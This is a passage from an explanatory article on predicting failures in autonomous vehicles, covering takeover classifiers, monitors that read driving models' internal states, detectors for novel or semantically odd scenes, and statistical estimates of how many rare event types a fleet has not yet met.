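| Ten-second windows per takeover | 360 | 36,000 |
| Correct alarms per takeover | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| False alarms per takeover | 54 | 5,400 |
| False alarms per hour | 54 | 54 |
| Precision | 1.6% | 0.016% |

The driver of the more reliable car hears just as many alarms per hour, but only about one in 6,300 precedes a takeover, so few people would keep responding to them for long.

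False alarms in real driving are not independent of one another. A program that mistakes slow driving for trouble might sound the alarm throughout a traffic jam, so the driver could hear a few long alarms instead of 54 short ones. If the 15 per cent rate holds for ordinary driving, the alarm would still be on for about nine minutes in every uneventful hour. Some false alarms may also be reasonable, because the system nearly failed before recovering.

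If takeovers happened once an hour, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.24 per cent, without any loss of detection, for half of the alarms to be correct. The published test is too small to show whether a program meets that standard. It included about 262 uninterrupted stretches, a tenth of the total, and a program with a false positive rate of 0.24 per cent would flag, on average, fewer than one of them. Developers would need to run the program over many hours of continuous driving and count the alarms.

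How much the alarm's precision matters depends on how the car responds to it. Kuhn suggests that the car could drive more cautiously when the failure probability is high. Driving a little more slowly for nine minutes an hour might be acceptable, but 54 takeover requests an hour would not be.

### Difficult places or coming failures

The uninterrupted stretches came from anywhere in the records, and the cars drove noticeably faster in them on average. A program could therefore do well in the test by telling busy junctions from open roads, without detecting how well the system was driving. The state classifier seems to have done this to some extent, since it tended to miss takeovers at unusually high speeds and to raise false alarms when the car was driving slowly and without trouble. The combined program's errors show no such simple pattern.

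Before some takeovers, the surroundings provide almost the only evidence. Kuhn notes that a pedestrian may step into the road without warning, and that the surroundings then indicate only how likely such an event is. Seven seconds earlier, the pedestrian may still have been standing on the pavement, so a program could at most recognise the kind of place where people cross. This is useful, but a car's map could supply some of the same information. A more demanding test would compare takeovers at a junction with uneventful drives through the same junction.

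The way Kuhn divided the data raises a similar doubt. Kuhn used 80 per cent of the stretches for training, 10 for tuning and 10 for the final test, but does not mention keeping roads, days or drives separate across the three sets. Test cars driving around one city for months will presumably pass the same places repeatedly. In one correctly predicted failure, several of the image networks Kuhn compared responded to a crane on a building site, though the network chosen for the final program responded to a traffic light and the car ahead. If the same crane appeared in both the training and the test data, a network could have learned that this particular site was troublesome without learning anything about building sites in general.

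Two takeovers a minute apart on the same drive could also have been on opposite sides of the split. Daftry and colleagues largely avoided this by keeping continuous sequences of images together. Kuhn did take one precaution against memorised places by rotating the planned paths so that the network couldn't learn the car's compass direction. How far the accuracy would drop on roads in another city is unknown.

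In the dissertation's limitations section, Kuhn discusses neither the split nor the false alarms to expect in continuous driving. The main limitation Kuhn gives for disengagement prediction is that a developer needs months of test drives and a large number of failures before the method works at all. Kuhn is more direct about another part of the project, a program that predicts errors in labelling the pixels of an image. The program can detect only failures that involve visual patterns from its training data, a limitation Kuhn calls inherent to introspection.

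Steinbach remarks that novel scenes remain hard on the first encounter. The state data can partly help, because a car that is handling an unfamiliar scene badly may start to brake or steer erratically, whatever the cause. But if the driving system does not detect anything unusual, the car may continue smoothly until it is too late. Kuhn therefore proposes adding a separate detector for unfamiliar input.

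The results also combine disengagements started by the car's own checks with those started by the driver. The system has already detected a problem in the first kind but may not have detected one in the second, where a warning is most needed. Kuhn leaves separating the two to future work, so the 86 per cent doesn't show how many of the more dangerous, driver-initiated disengagements the program would catch.

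### Reading the driving model's internal numbers

Kuhn's program treats the car as a black box. Several newer programs use the numbers that an end-to-end driving model computes before it produces a plan. If the model represents a cyclist as a threat but plans a path that ignores the cyclist, the conflict might show up in those numbers first.

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built such a monitor for three driving models: DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD. All three keep separate lists of numbers for the surrounding road users, the car itself and the features of the road. The monitor multiplies each number in a list by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives every item a risk score ℓ. It then combines the scores of all N items:

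g = log[(exp ℓ₁ + … + exp ℓ_N) / N]

A standard function turns g into a warning score between 0 and 1. The formula for g keeps many harmless items from cancelling out one dangerous item. Suppose nine items score −4 and a cyclist scores 2. A plain average would give −3.4 and a warning score of only 0.03, but the formula gives about −0.28 and a warning score of 0.43.

Liang and colleagues ran the driving models on the 220 simulated routes of Bench2Drive and recorded every collision, missed red light or stop sign, and departure from the route. They trained the monitor on 132 routes to predict whether one of these would occur within two seconds, tuned it on 44 others, and tested it on the remaining 44.

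The table gives results with the alarm set to a false positive rate of at most 5 per cent. For comparison, it includes a simpler monitor that measures how much the model's recent plans and controls have changed. A failure counts as caught if an alarm sounded in the two seconds before it, and the average warning time counts missed failures as zero.

| Driving model | AUC | Failures caught | Average warning | Caught by simpler monitor |
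|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 49.7% | 0.70 s | 50.5% |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 72.5% | 1.12 s | 57.3% |
| VAD | 0.853 | 71.3% | 1.23 s | 72.3% |

The new monitor was better than the simpler one at separating dangerous moments from safe ones, and it gave slightly more warning in every case, but it caught clearly more failures only with UniAD. A warning of about a second is too short for a person to take over, though it could be enough to start automatic braking. These figures aren't directly comparable with Kuhn's, which are for takeovers on real roads, predicted further in advance.

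At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the alarm would still be on for three minutes in an uneventful hour. But the monitor adds less than 3 per cent to the driving model's computing time.

A monitor may not need the internal numbers at all. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested this with VAD on recorded drives. They counted a failure when the model's planned path was more than two metres, on average, from the path the human drove over the next three seconds. A monitor given 512 of VAD's internal numbers reached an AUC of 0.868, while one given only 24 numbers, describing the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path, reached 0.924. Adding the internal numbers to those 24 did not improve the result (0.917).

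The planned path helps define this kind of failure, so a monitor given that path has an advantage. Advani and colleagues therefore also tested failures that depend on things the 24 numbers leave out. For plans that touched the edge of the road, the smaller monitor still did better, at 0.818 against 0.780. For plans that passed within a metre of another road user, both monitors scored about 0.70, a rather poor result.

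They also found that a high score can come from a shortcut. In one test, monitors had to predict whether the planned path would end up pointing more than 10 degrees away from the human's. A monitor that received only the navigation command, such as an instruction to turn, reached an AUC of 0.795, because large direction errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Among sharply curved paths, where most of these errors occur, every monitor performed close to chance. The monitors had mostly learned to distinguish turning from driving straight. This makes it more plausible that Kuhn's classifiers, which were not tested this way, get part of their accuracy from recognising difficult types of driving.

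The two 2026 papers don't directly contradict each other. Liang and colleagues compared their monitor with methods based on hand-written rules, but not with a monitor trained on the car's motion and planned path. Advani and colleagues tested such a monitor, but on recordings, in which the model's mistakes never lead to a crash. Until someone compares the two kinds of monitor in a closed-loop test, a developer has good reason to try the simpler inputs, motion and planned path, first. Liang and colleagues' results also support this. When they removed the numbers describing the car itself from the finished DriveTransformer monitor, the share of failures it caught on a new set of routes fell from 68.1 to 41.1 per cent. Removing the other road users reduced it only to 63.1 per cent.

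Their monitor was also tested on new routes, unlike the Munich program. With the alarm thresholds fixed in advance, it caught 69 to 72 per cent of failures on 220 new Bench2Drive routes, depending on the driving model, and 50 to 68 per cent on 20 routes from another benchmark. The false positive rate was between about 3 and 6 per cent. This is good evidence that a monitor can detect familiar kinds of failure on unfamiliar roads, at least within one simulator. However, the monitor was trained on the same driving models' earlier collisions and traffic violations, so its training would not cover a car's first encounter with a parade.

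## Recognising that a scene is new or resembles a known failure

Another kind of warning program compares the scene in front of the car with stored scenes and raises an alarm if none is similar. If the stored scenes include some where the system failed, the program can also detect that the current scene resembles a past failure. Both uses require a measure of how similar two scenes are.

### Turning a scene into numbers

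To compare scenes, developers run each image through an encoder, a neural network already trained on a large collection of pictures, and keep the list of numbers it produces, called a feature vector. The individual numbers have no simple meaning, but images with similar content tend to get similar vectors. Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly because a passing cloud changes nearly every pixel, while a child stepping off the kerb changes only a few. The best encoders tested in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) produce between 512 and 1,536 numbers per image.

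A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths. For vectors a and b it is

sim(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0.

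Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, turn this into a nearest-neighbour score. If e is the vector of the current scene, then

novelty(e) = −max sim(e, eᵢ)

where the maximum runs over all the stored scenes eᵢ, so only the closest match counts. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers score each stored scene against all the others and choose the value that 95 per cent of them stay below. The alarm will therefore go off in about 5 per cent of ordinary scenes, provided that these resemble the stored ones.

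That condition is easy to break. In a simulated driving test, Sinha and colleagues used CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions. The false positive rate was 5 per cent when the store included ordinary drives along the test routes, but 57 per cent when it held only drives along other routes, because the encoder's output also changed with harmless differences in scenery.

Developers can reduce this problem by choosing features that matter for the task. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses features from the network that controls the robot, and finds that novelty in these features indicates failure better than novelty in the raw images. In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2022), Rabiee, Basich and colleagues trained a robot to extract image features that accompany errors in its distance estimates. These features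 describe how a troublesome surface looks, not where it is, so the robot could use them to plan safer routes in places it had never visited. It failed over 80 per cent less often than with a planner that only counted past failures at each location.

### Two banks and four outcomes

Sinha and colleagues store only ordinary scenes. An invented example with three numbers per scene shows what a second bank, for failures, would add. The ordinary bank holds an empty road, (1, 0, 0), and pedestrians on a marked crossing, (3, 4, 0). The failure bank holds the street cleaner, (0, 4, 3). Two scenes count as near if their similarity is at least 0.9.

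| New scene | Vector | Closest ordinary scene | Closest failure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street with a parked car | (4, 1, 0) | 0.97 | 0.19 | Near ordinary |
| Road worker stepping out from behind a van | (0, 1, 1) | 0.57 | 0.99 | Near failure |
| Street cleaner on a busy crossing | (3, 8, 3) | 0.91 | 0.91 | Near both |
| Parade float | (2, 0, 3) | 0.55 | 0.50 | Near neither |

For the cleaner on the crossing, the similarity to the stored failure is (3×0 + 8×4 + 3×3) / (9.06 × 5), or 0.91.

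The car has no reason to change its driving on the quiet street, but it does near the road worker. Because developers know what went wrong with the street cleaner, they can have the car slow down early or leave more room. Classifiers trained on past takeovers, such as Kuhn's, do a similar job, but they combine all the failures in one network. A bank of past failures shows which earlier case triggered the alarm, and developers can add a new failure without retraining anything.

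At the busy crossing, the features don't separate a situation that went well from one that went badly. The difference may lie in a detail the encoder didn't capture, such as which way the worker was facing. The car could look at more neighbours and count how many ended in a takeover. But the banks probably contain a much larger share of failures than ordinary driving does, so this count would overstate the risk.

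The scores show that the parade float has no close precedent, but not whether it is dangerous. Whether a scene counts as unprecedented also depends on the threshold. If developers required a similarity of 0.95, the cleaner on the busy crossing would count as unprecedented too.

### Traffic lights on a truck

Some scenes are new only because they combine familiar things in an unusual way. A Tesla once encountered a truck carrying traffic lights that were not in use, and its display showed a stream of signals passing through the car. The system correctly identified the traffic lights but should have ignored them. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, call this kind of combination a semantic anomaly.

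They rebuilt the case in the CARLA simulator, along with stop signs pictured on billboards and out-of-place objects such as a boat or an elephant in the next lane. The simulated car obeyed any stop sign or traffic light it detected, so false ones made it stop in the middle of junctions or on the freeway. The tests show how the main kinds of detector cope with such scenes.

One kind of method measures reconstruction error. A neural network called an autoencoder compresses each image into a short code and tries to rebuild the image from it. After training on ordinary scenes it rebuilds them well, so a poor reconstruction suggests something new. But it may also rebuild a familiar object well when the object is in the wrong place, or rebuild a harmless object badly because its texture is unusual. Elhafsi and colleagues tested an autoencoder on a robot arm that had to put coloured blocks into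 bowls. It flagged 51 per cent of the scenes with an added object that the robot might confuse with a block or bowl, but also 24 per cent of those with a clearly different object. A language model given written descriptions of the scenes flagged 86 and 16 per cent respectively.

A related method predicts what the scene will look like next and treats a large error as a sign of novelty. *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2026) tested this on recorded movements of road users. Its average precision, which measures how well a ranking places true anomalies near the top, was 0.512, a small gain over 0.436 for a random ranking. Simple prediction that assumes constant speed can even rank difficult scenes below easy ones, because a slow approach to a difficult manoeuvre is easy to predict.

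Distance and density detectors work on feature vectors. The nearest-neighbour score belongs to this group. A density model instead fits a smooth probability distribution to the ordinary vectors and raises an alarm where the probability is low. Keser and colleagues fitted such models to street scenes from Cityscapes, an established driving dataset, and set the threshold so that 95 per cent of ordinary images passed. Their best combination then missed 16 per cent of real images with unexpected obstacles on the road. With a different encoder, the same type of density model missed 76 per cent, so the choice of features matters a great deal. (The paper calls this miss rate a false positive rate, because it treats "ordinary" as the positive answer.)

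These detectors respond strongly to appearance. The best combination caught every image with artificial raindrops on the lens, but missed about 35 per cent of real rainy scenes without them. The truck is even harder to detect, because trucks and traffic lights both look ordinary. Elhafsi and colleagues tested a distance measure that accounts for how much each feature normally varies. It caught 47 per cent of the truck cases and 31 per cent of the billboards.

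HG-DAgger uses disagreement within an ensemble of networks as a danger signal, and this disagreement can also reveal unfamiliar input. But the networks may all make the same mistake, especially if they were trained on the same data. For example, every network might correctly recognise the stop sign on the billboard without detecting that it doesn't apply to traffic.

Elhafsi and colleagues tested SCOD rather than an ensemble, but the two are based on a similar idea. SCOD estimates how uncertain a single network should be, given how firmly its training data fixed its internal numbers. It caught 63 per cent of the truck cases but only 13 per cent of the billboard cases. The truck figure may be higher partly because the object detector often failed to recognise the simulated truck model.

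Finally, developers can ask a language model whether the scene makes sense. Elhafsi and colleagues used an object detector to list what was in view, and a language model reasoned step by step about whether any of it could confuse the car. The method caught 84 per cent of the truck cases and 92 per cent of all anomalies, but it raised an alarm in 46 per cent of observations on ordinary drives past traffic lights. The main cause was the object detector, which sometimes reported billboards that weren't there. With perfect object lists, the language model caught every anomaly, and false alarms at ordinary traffic lights fell to 15 per cent. The scoring was fairly generous, since a single alarm at any point while the anomaly was in view counted as a success.

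The language model caught only 9 per cent of the object detector's mistakes, while SCOD caught 80 per cent at a similar rate of false alarms. A car may need both, because SCOD checks whether the system has identified the objects correctly and the language model checks whether their arrangement makes sense.

### Fast comparison, slow reasoning

Reasoning in words takes time, so Sinha and colleagues use it only when a faster check finds something unusual. This check turns the list of detected objects into a vector and applies the nearest-neighbour score. If it raises an alarm, they use a larger language model to assess whether the anomaly matters and, if so, to choose one of several prepared fallback manoeuvres.

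On the simulated driving failures, the fast stage caught 95 per cent of anomalies with a false positive rate of 5 per cent when it used Mistral, a language model with about seven billion parameters. GPT-4, asked directly for a verdict, caught 74 per cent with a false positive rate of 19 per cent. The fast stage seems to benefit from comparing scenes with past experience, since GPT-4 had no record of what was normal for this car. However, the fast stage worked from perfect object lists supplied by the simulator. With camera images and CLIP, it caught 86 per cent at the same false positive rate, but only on familiar routes.

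In separate tests on written scene descriptions, accuracy rose steadily as the bank covered a larger share of the ordinary kinds of object, but adding more randomly chosen scenes helped less and less. Variety mattered more than volume, so another million miles on the same motorway would probably add little.

On a small onboard computer, finding the objects took 0.025 seconds and computing the vector with Mistral took 0.32 seconds. A much smaller model computed the vector in 0.028 seconds but caught only 69 per cent of anomalies. GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning was much slower, averaging 18.9 seconds over an internet connection. On written scenes for an air taxi, GPT-4 classified 89 per cent of dangerous anomalies and 10 per cent of harmless ones as needing a fallback.

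While the slow stage is working, the vehicle's planner chooses only movements that keep all the fallbacks possible, which usually means slowing down. In 500 simulated scenarios, a drone using this planner always reached the fallback that the language model had selected, compared with 23 per cent of the time for a planner that ignored the delay. The planner has to assume a maximum delay, which Sinha and colleagues set at 1.5 seconds in the simulation, far less than GPT-4 took in their measurements. In a real flight with a faster model, a keyboard on the ground set off the first alarm, and the language model correctly let the drone land.

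### Results on driving images and video

*Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest recent result on real driving images. The researchers used vision-language models, which process images as well as text. A large model first described the road, signs and signals, moving objects and weather, then judged whether they fit together. The researchers used these descriptions and judgements to label about 10,000 images, and people checked and corrected roughly half. The researchers then trained a model with seven billion parameters to make the judgement in one step.

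This smaller model caught 90.8 per cent of anomalies, with overall accuracy of 93.8 per cent. If the test set was evenly split between normal and anomalous images, as its description suggests, the false positive rate was about 3 per cent. The training and test images come from the same collection, so the result is better evidence about familiar kinds of anomaly than about new ones.

Video has proved harder. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) used a model of the same size without training it for the task. Better software and less precise arithmetic cut the time per judgement from about 25 seconds to 0.5. On scripted clips for the British driving theory test, the model caught 51 of 66 hazards but also flagged 84 of 180 normal cases. Storing its numbers in a more compressed format saved another 0.05 seconds, but the model then caught only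 7 hazards.

A different approach is to check what the car does. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, first ask a vision-language model whether the scene calls for the car to continue, slow, stop or wait. The model sees only video from before the outcome. They then compare its answer with how the car moved. The method counts a stop sign on a billboard as an anomaly only if the car brakes for it.

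They tested this on 235 clips produced by a video generator. The method caught 77.3 per cent of the wrong actions, with a false positive rate of 12 per cent. Asking the same model for a verdict on the video alone caught 53.6 per cent, with a false positive rate of 7.2 per cent. A closely related version caught 65 of 70 needless reactions to harmless things, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. The median time per clip was 46.9 seconds.

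| Detector | Test material | Anomalies caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhafsi and colleagues, language model | Simulated drives | 92% | 22% |
| Sinha and colleagues, fast stage | Simulated drives, perfect object lists | 95% | 5% |
| Keser and colleagues, density model | Real images of obstacles | 84% | 5% |
| Brusnicki and colleagues | Real images | 91% | about 3% |
| Runwal and colleagues | Hazard-test video | 77% | 47% |
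| Adejumo and colleagues | Generated video | 77% | 12% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because each test defines an anomaly differently. The two video monitors used fairly small models with no special training, so their results don't show what the best current models could do.

However, training a monitor on example scenes may not help it with new kinds of scene. Adejumo and colleagues trained part of their monitor this way. Its accuracy was 94 per cent when the test clips were variations on scenarios from the training set, but about 73 per cent when whole groups of scenarios were missing from that set. The untrained version had reached 82 per cent, so the training had probably reduced the monitor's ability to recognise unfamiliar situations.

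### What ordinary data can't teach

Most of these detectors have to learn what is ordinary without examples of everything that is not. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when this is possible. They call detection learnable if some training method gets closer and closer to the best available detector as it receives more ordinary examples. In symbols, the method A must satisfy

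E[R(A(S)) − min R(h)] ≤ ε(n)

Here S is a sample of n ordinary examples, A(S) is the detector the method builds from S, and R is a detector's error on a mixture of ordinary and new cases. The minimum is over all detectors h the method could have chosen, E is the average over possible samples, and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The same method has to meet this standard for every combination of ordinary and new data under consideration.

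No method can do this if the combinations include every conceivable one, because ordinary and new scenes can overlap. Suppose snowy streets occur among both. The best detector treats them as ordinary if new scenes are rare and as new if new scenes are common, but ordinary examples don't show how common new scenes will be.

Detection can be impossible even when familiar and new scenes don't overlap. Fang, Li and colleagues prove this for detectors of limited complexity that can accept an unlimited number of different scenes as ordinary. As a rough example, suppose the training data include snow by day and dry roads by night. A detector could treat snow at night as a natural extension of the two or as something new. The data fit both choices, and more examples of the same kind won't show which is right.

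The paper also shows that detection is learnable in some cases, such as when new images differ clearly from ordinary ones in both content and style. That fits the experiments fairly well, since heavy artificial fog is easy to detect and the traffic lights on a truck are not. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the theory to the AUC, the measure of ranking used for the warning programs, and again concluded that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

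Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find the earlier theory too pessimistic about methods that work reasonably well in practice. Several of that theory's negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard than uniform learnability that lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case.

A detector could still be useful on the streets where a fleet drives, because the impossibility results concern guarantees across a whole class of possible worlds, most of which no car will ever encounter. Knowledge from other sources can also narrow the possibilities. For example, a language model may have learned about parades from text. But a good test result applies only to the kinds of novelty in the test, and ordinary driving data can't show which other kinds the fleet will encounter.

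### New scenes and dangerous ones

Scenes that a detector flags as new are often not dangerous. Keser and colleagues' best detector, fitted to Cityscapes, flagged practically every image from an Indian driving dataset as new, though millions of people drive through such streets every day. A developer entering a new country would want to know that the scenes differ from the training data, but a car that slowed down for every one of them would be unusable.

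Unfamiliarity is somewhat linked to error. Keser and colleagues also ran networks trained on Cityscapes on the Indian images. These networks label each pixel as road, car, person and so on, and are usually scored by how much the labelled areas overlap with the true ones. For one network, the average overlap was 43.6 per cent on all the images and 49.4 per cent on the quarter that the detector rated most familiar. Discarding three quarters of the images therefore improved the result by only about six percentage points, and many errors remained in the familiar-looking images.

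Failures can also happen in scenes that look ordinary. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) analyses simulated collisions of an end-to-end model called DiffusionDrive. In 95.9 per cent of them, the model had detected the other road user beforehand, and the figure was almost the same for a second model, SparseDrive. DiffusionDrive crashed in more than half of the frontal encounters and in half of the side encounters, although it was best at detecting road users who came from the side. A model can detect everyone in an unusual scene, so the high detection rate doesn't prove that the situations were familiar. But an alarm for unrecognised objects would have prevented few of these crashes.

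A car therefore also needs a way to predict failures, such as the monitor that Liang and colleagues built from a driving model's internal numbers. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) likewise treats novelty detection as only one part of monitoring, alongside checks on the sensors, data flow and the model's outputs.

### After the alarm

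The car first has to decide whether to trust the alarm. A detector that checks ten images a second and wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary ones would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour. If the errors were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would cut this to about four and delay detection by 0.2 seconds. But successive images are nearly identical, and so are the detector's errors on them, so the car has to wait longer for the same benefit. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats the problem as detecting when the pattern in a series of prediction errors changes, and weighs the delay in detecting a real change against the average time between false alarms.

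After that, the car can slow down, stop or ask for help. The table compares how long each step takes if the car begins it at 50 kilometres per hour. In these calculations, the car brakes fairly firmly, at 3 metres per second squared, and otherwise keeps a constant speed.

| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fast comparison with the small model (Sinha and colleagues) | 0.05 s | 0.7 m |
| Vision-language verdict (Runwal and colleagues) | 0.5 s | 7 m |
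| GPT-4 reasoning (Sinha and colleagues) | 19 s | 260 m |
| Check of the car's action (Adejumo and colleagues) | 47 s | 650 m |
| Slowing to 30 km/h | 1.9 s | 21 m |
| Stopping | 4.6 s | 32 m |
| Takeover by an inattentive driver | up to 30 s | up to 420 m |

Slowing down is the least disruptive response to an alarm that may be false. From 30 kilometres per hour, the car can stop within another 12 metres, and a collision at that speed has about a third of the energy of one at 50. If the scene is harmless, the passengers lose only a few seconds. Slowing down also gives a slower program or a person time to judge the scene, though the car would have to crawl or stop to wait for the slowest programs in the table.

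A driver who is already watching the road can take over quickly. A remote assistant has to receive the request, look at the camera images and understand the scene before answering, so the car needs to stay safe on its own until then. Many cars may also need help at once, as during the San Francisco power cut.

Stopping is safe only in a suitable place. A car that brakes suddenly may get hit from behind, and one that stops in a junction, on railway tracks or in front of a fire station can endanger people not involved in the original problem. The Waymo car on the bridge in Venice avoided hitting the crowd but blocked the street for 45 minutes. A few metres can also matter. In one of Adejumo and colleagues' scenarios, a fire hose full of water lies across the lane, and a car that stops slightly too late may end up on top of it. The right response is to stop in front of the hose and wait until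 someone waves the car through.

In the case of the truck carrying traffic lights, the car's mistake was to stop. A monitor that detected the anomaly and triggered an emergency stop would leave the car standing on the freeway again. The car should ignore the lights and keep driving, so the monitor has to identify what is odd about the scene.

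## What the statistics of rare events allow

How often a car meets a scene with no stored precedent depends on how many kinds of event its fleet has not yet encountered. Nobody can list them, but simple probability gives some idea of how quickly the fleet will encounter them.

### Kinds a fleet has not yet met

Suppose that one kind of event, such as a parade float in the road, turns up at random at an average rate of p per mile. The chance of not meeting it in any one mile is 1 − p, so the chance of still not having met it after n miles is

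(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

where e is about 2.718. If the event happens once per 100 million miles and the fleet has driven 100 million miles, then pn is 1, and the chance that the fleet has never met it is about 37 per cent.

Suppose there are 100,000 such kinds, all equally rare. Together they produce one strange event every 1,000 miles. After 100 million miles, the fleet has met about 100,000 strange events, but many are repeats, and about 36,800 kinds remain unseen. The fleet still meets a new kind about every 2,700 miles. At 380,000 miles a day, roughly what Waymo's cars were driving in mid-2026, it would meet about 140 new kinds a day.

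Suppose the tail is short, with only 1,000 kinds of strange event, each occurring once per million miles. Strange events are as frequent as before, one every 1,000 miles, but the fleet soon runs out of new kinds. The table shows the average distance to the next new kind.

| Miles already driven | 1,000 kinds, each once per million miles | 100,000 kinds, each once per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
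| 1 million | 2,700 miles | 1,010 miles |
| 10 million | 22 million miles | 1,100 miles |
| 100 million | practically never | 2,700 miles |
| 1 billion | practically never | 22 million miles |

Even the longer tail has few new kinds of event left after a billion miles, but only because all of its kinds are equally rare. Real roads presumably also have much rarer ones. If another million kinds each occur once per billion miles, a fleet that has driven a billion miles has met nearly all of the original 100,000 but still meets a new kind every 2,700 miles.

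Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, expects open roads to have a tail of this sort. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), he argues that companies can't catch every edge case and that the useful question is whether they can catch enough for people to accept the remaining risk. Counting the kinds of edge case doesn't answer that question, because a harmless kind counts as much as a fatal one. Koopman compares the problem to studying a lottery by looking at a million tickets. The sample will almost certainly miss the grand prize, the outcome that matters most.

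The calculation also assumes that events arrive independently and at steady rates. A power cut breaks this assumption because it produces hundreds of junctions without working traffic lights in one evening, and then perhaps none for months. Moving to a new city also breaks it, since the cars may meet many unfamiliar local habits in the first week.

### Estimating the unseen share from a log

A developer doesn't know how many kinds there are or how rare each one is. A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, gets around this. The Good-Turing estimate is

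chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all events recorded

To see why it works, suppose a kind of event occurs at an average rate of p per mile. The chance that a fleet has met it exactly once in n miles is about pn × e^(−pn). The chance that the fleet has not met it but does so in the next mile is about p × e^(−pn), which is the first chance divided by n. This relation holds for every kind, common or rare, so it also holds for the sum over all kinds. The number of kinds seen once, divided by the miles driven, therefore estimates how many new kinds the fleet will meet per mile. Dividing by the number of events instead estimates the share of events that will be new. In the example with 100,000 kinds, the fleet has met about 36,800 exactly once in 100,000 events, so 37 per cent of the next events should be new, which agrees with the direct calculation.

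Here is an invented log of 200 takeovers over 100,000 miles:

| Kind of situation | Takeovers |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 80 |
| Double-parked van | 50 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 30 |
| Roadworks | 20 |
| Animal on the road | 6 |
| Police officer directing traffic | 4 |
| Ten other kinds, once each | 10 |

The estimate is 10/200, so about one in 20 of the next takeovers will be of a new kind, or one every 10,000 miles. This figure is rough because chance could easily have produced six or fourteen kinds seen only once, instead of ten.

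Retraining also changes the log, so a rising share of new kinds of takeover can be a sign of progress. If the developers fix the cut-ins completely, those 80 takeovers disappear and the share of new kinds rises to 10/120, or about 8 per cent, even though new kinds occur no more often per mile than before.

A more serious difficulty is that developers have to decide what counts as a separate kind of takeover. Estimates from the same 200 takeovers differ greatly depending on how finely the developers divide them.

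| How developers divide the log | Kinds | Seen once | Estimated share of new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road users, objects or road layout | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| By situation, as above | 16 | 10 | 5% |
| By situation, weather and lighting | 70 | 42 | 21% |
| Every takeover separately | 200 | 200 | 100% |

All of these divisions are valid, but for predicting how well the car will perform, two scenes are of the same kind if a model that has learned to handle one can also handle the other. These groups depend on the model and may not match any category a person would choose, as Feldman (2019) points out for a similar setting in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* Developers can find these groups only by testing the model on scenes it wasn't trained on.

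### When different scenes count as one

If a model generalises well enough for each lesson to cover 100 of the 100,000 rare kinds, there are only 1,000 groups to learn. Each group turns up once per million miles, as in the short tail in the earlier table. After 100 million miles the fleet has almost certainly met every group, although 36,800 of the original kinds are still unseen. The length of the tail therefore depends on the model as well as the streets.

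The counting argument therefore shows that a model can't succeed by storing cases one at a time. It doesn't prove that learning from past failures can't work, because one lesson may cover many cases, and experiments have to determine how many.

Some scenes, like the truck carrying traffic lights, are new only as a combination of familiar things, so much depends on whether models can combine what they learned separately. For example, 200 ordinary features of a street scene can form about 1.3 million different groups of three. No fleet will record all of those groups, but a fleet could easily record each feature by itself.

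Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) show in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that this can be enough in a simple case. Their model is linear, so it gives each feature a value and adds the values up. They prove that, if most training examples contain at most one rare feature, the model can learn the value of many features it has seen only once. It can then make good predictions for examples that combine several of them, even if no training example did. Noise in the training answers adds an error that grows at most in proportion to the number of such features.

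They then trained neural networks to add three handwritten digits. A network that processed each digit separately before combining the results did well on combinations it had never seen, while one that took in all three as a single picture did much worse. The researchers also added unfamiliar characters that each appeared exactly once in training. The first type of network could add new examples with two of those characters, provided it had memorised them. So the ability to combine depended on the network's design as well as its data.

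Adding up digits is much easier than reading a street, because a nine adds nine whatever is next to it. Koopman gives an example in which the meaning of a stop sign depends on the person next to it. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, so a model that only adds up features would treat them alike.

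Merging can also go too far, for example if a model treats a collapsed person like the fallen mannequin.

### Memorising a single case

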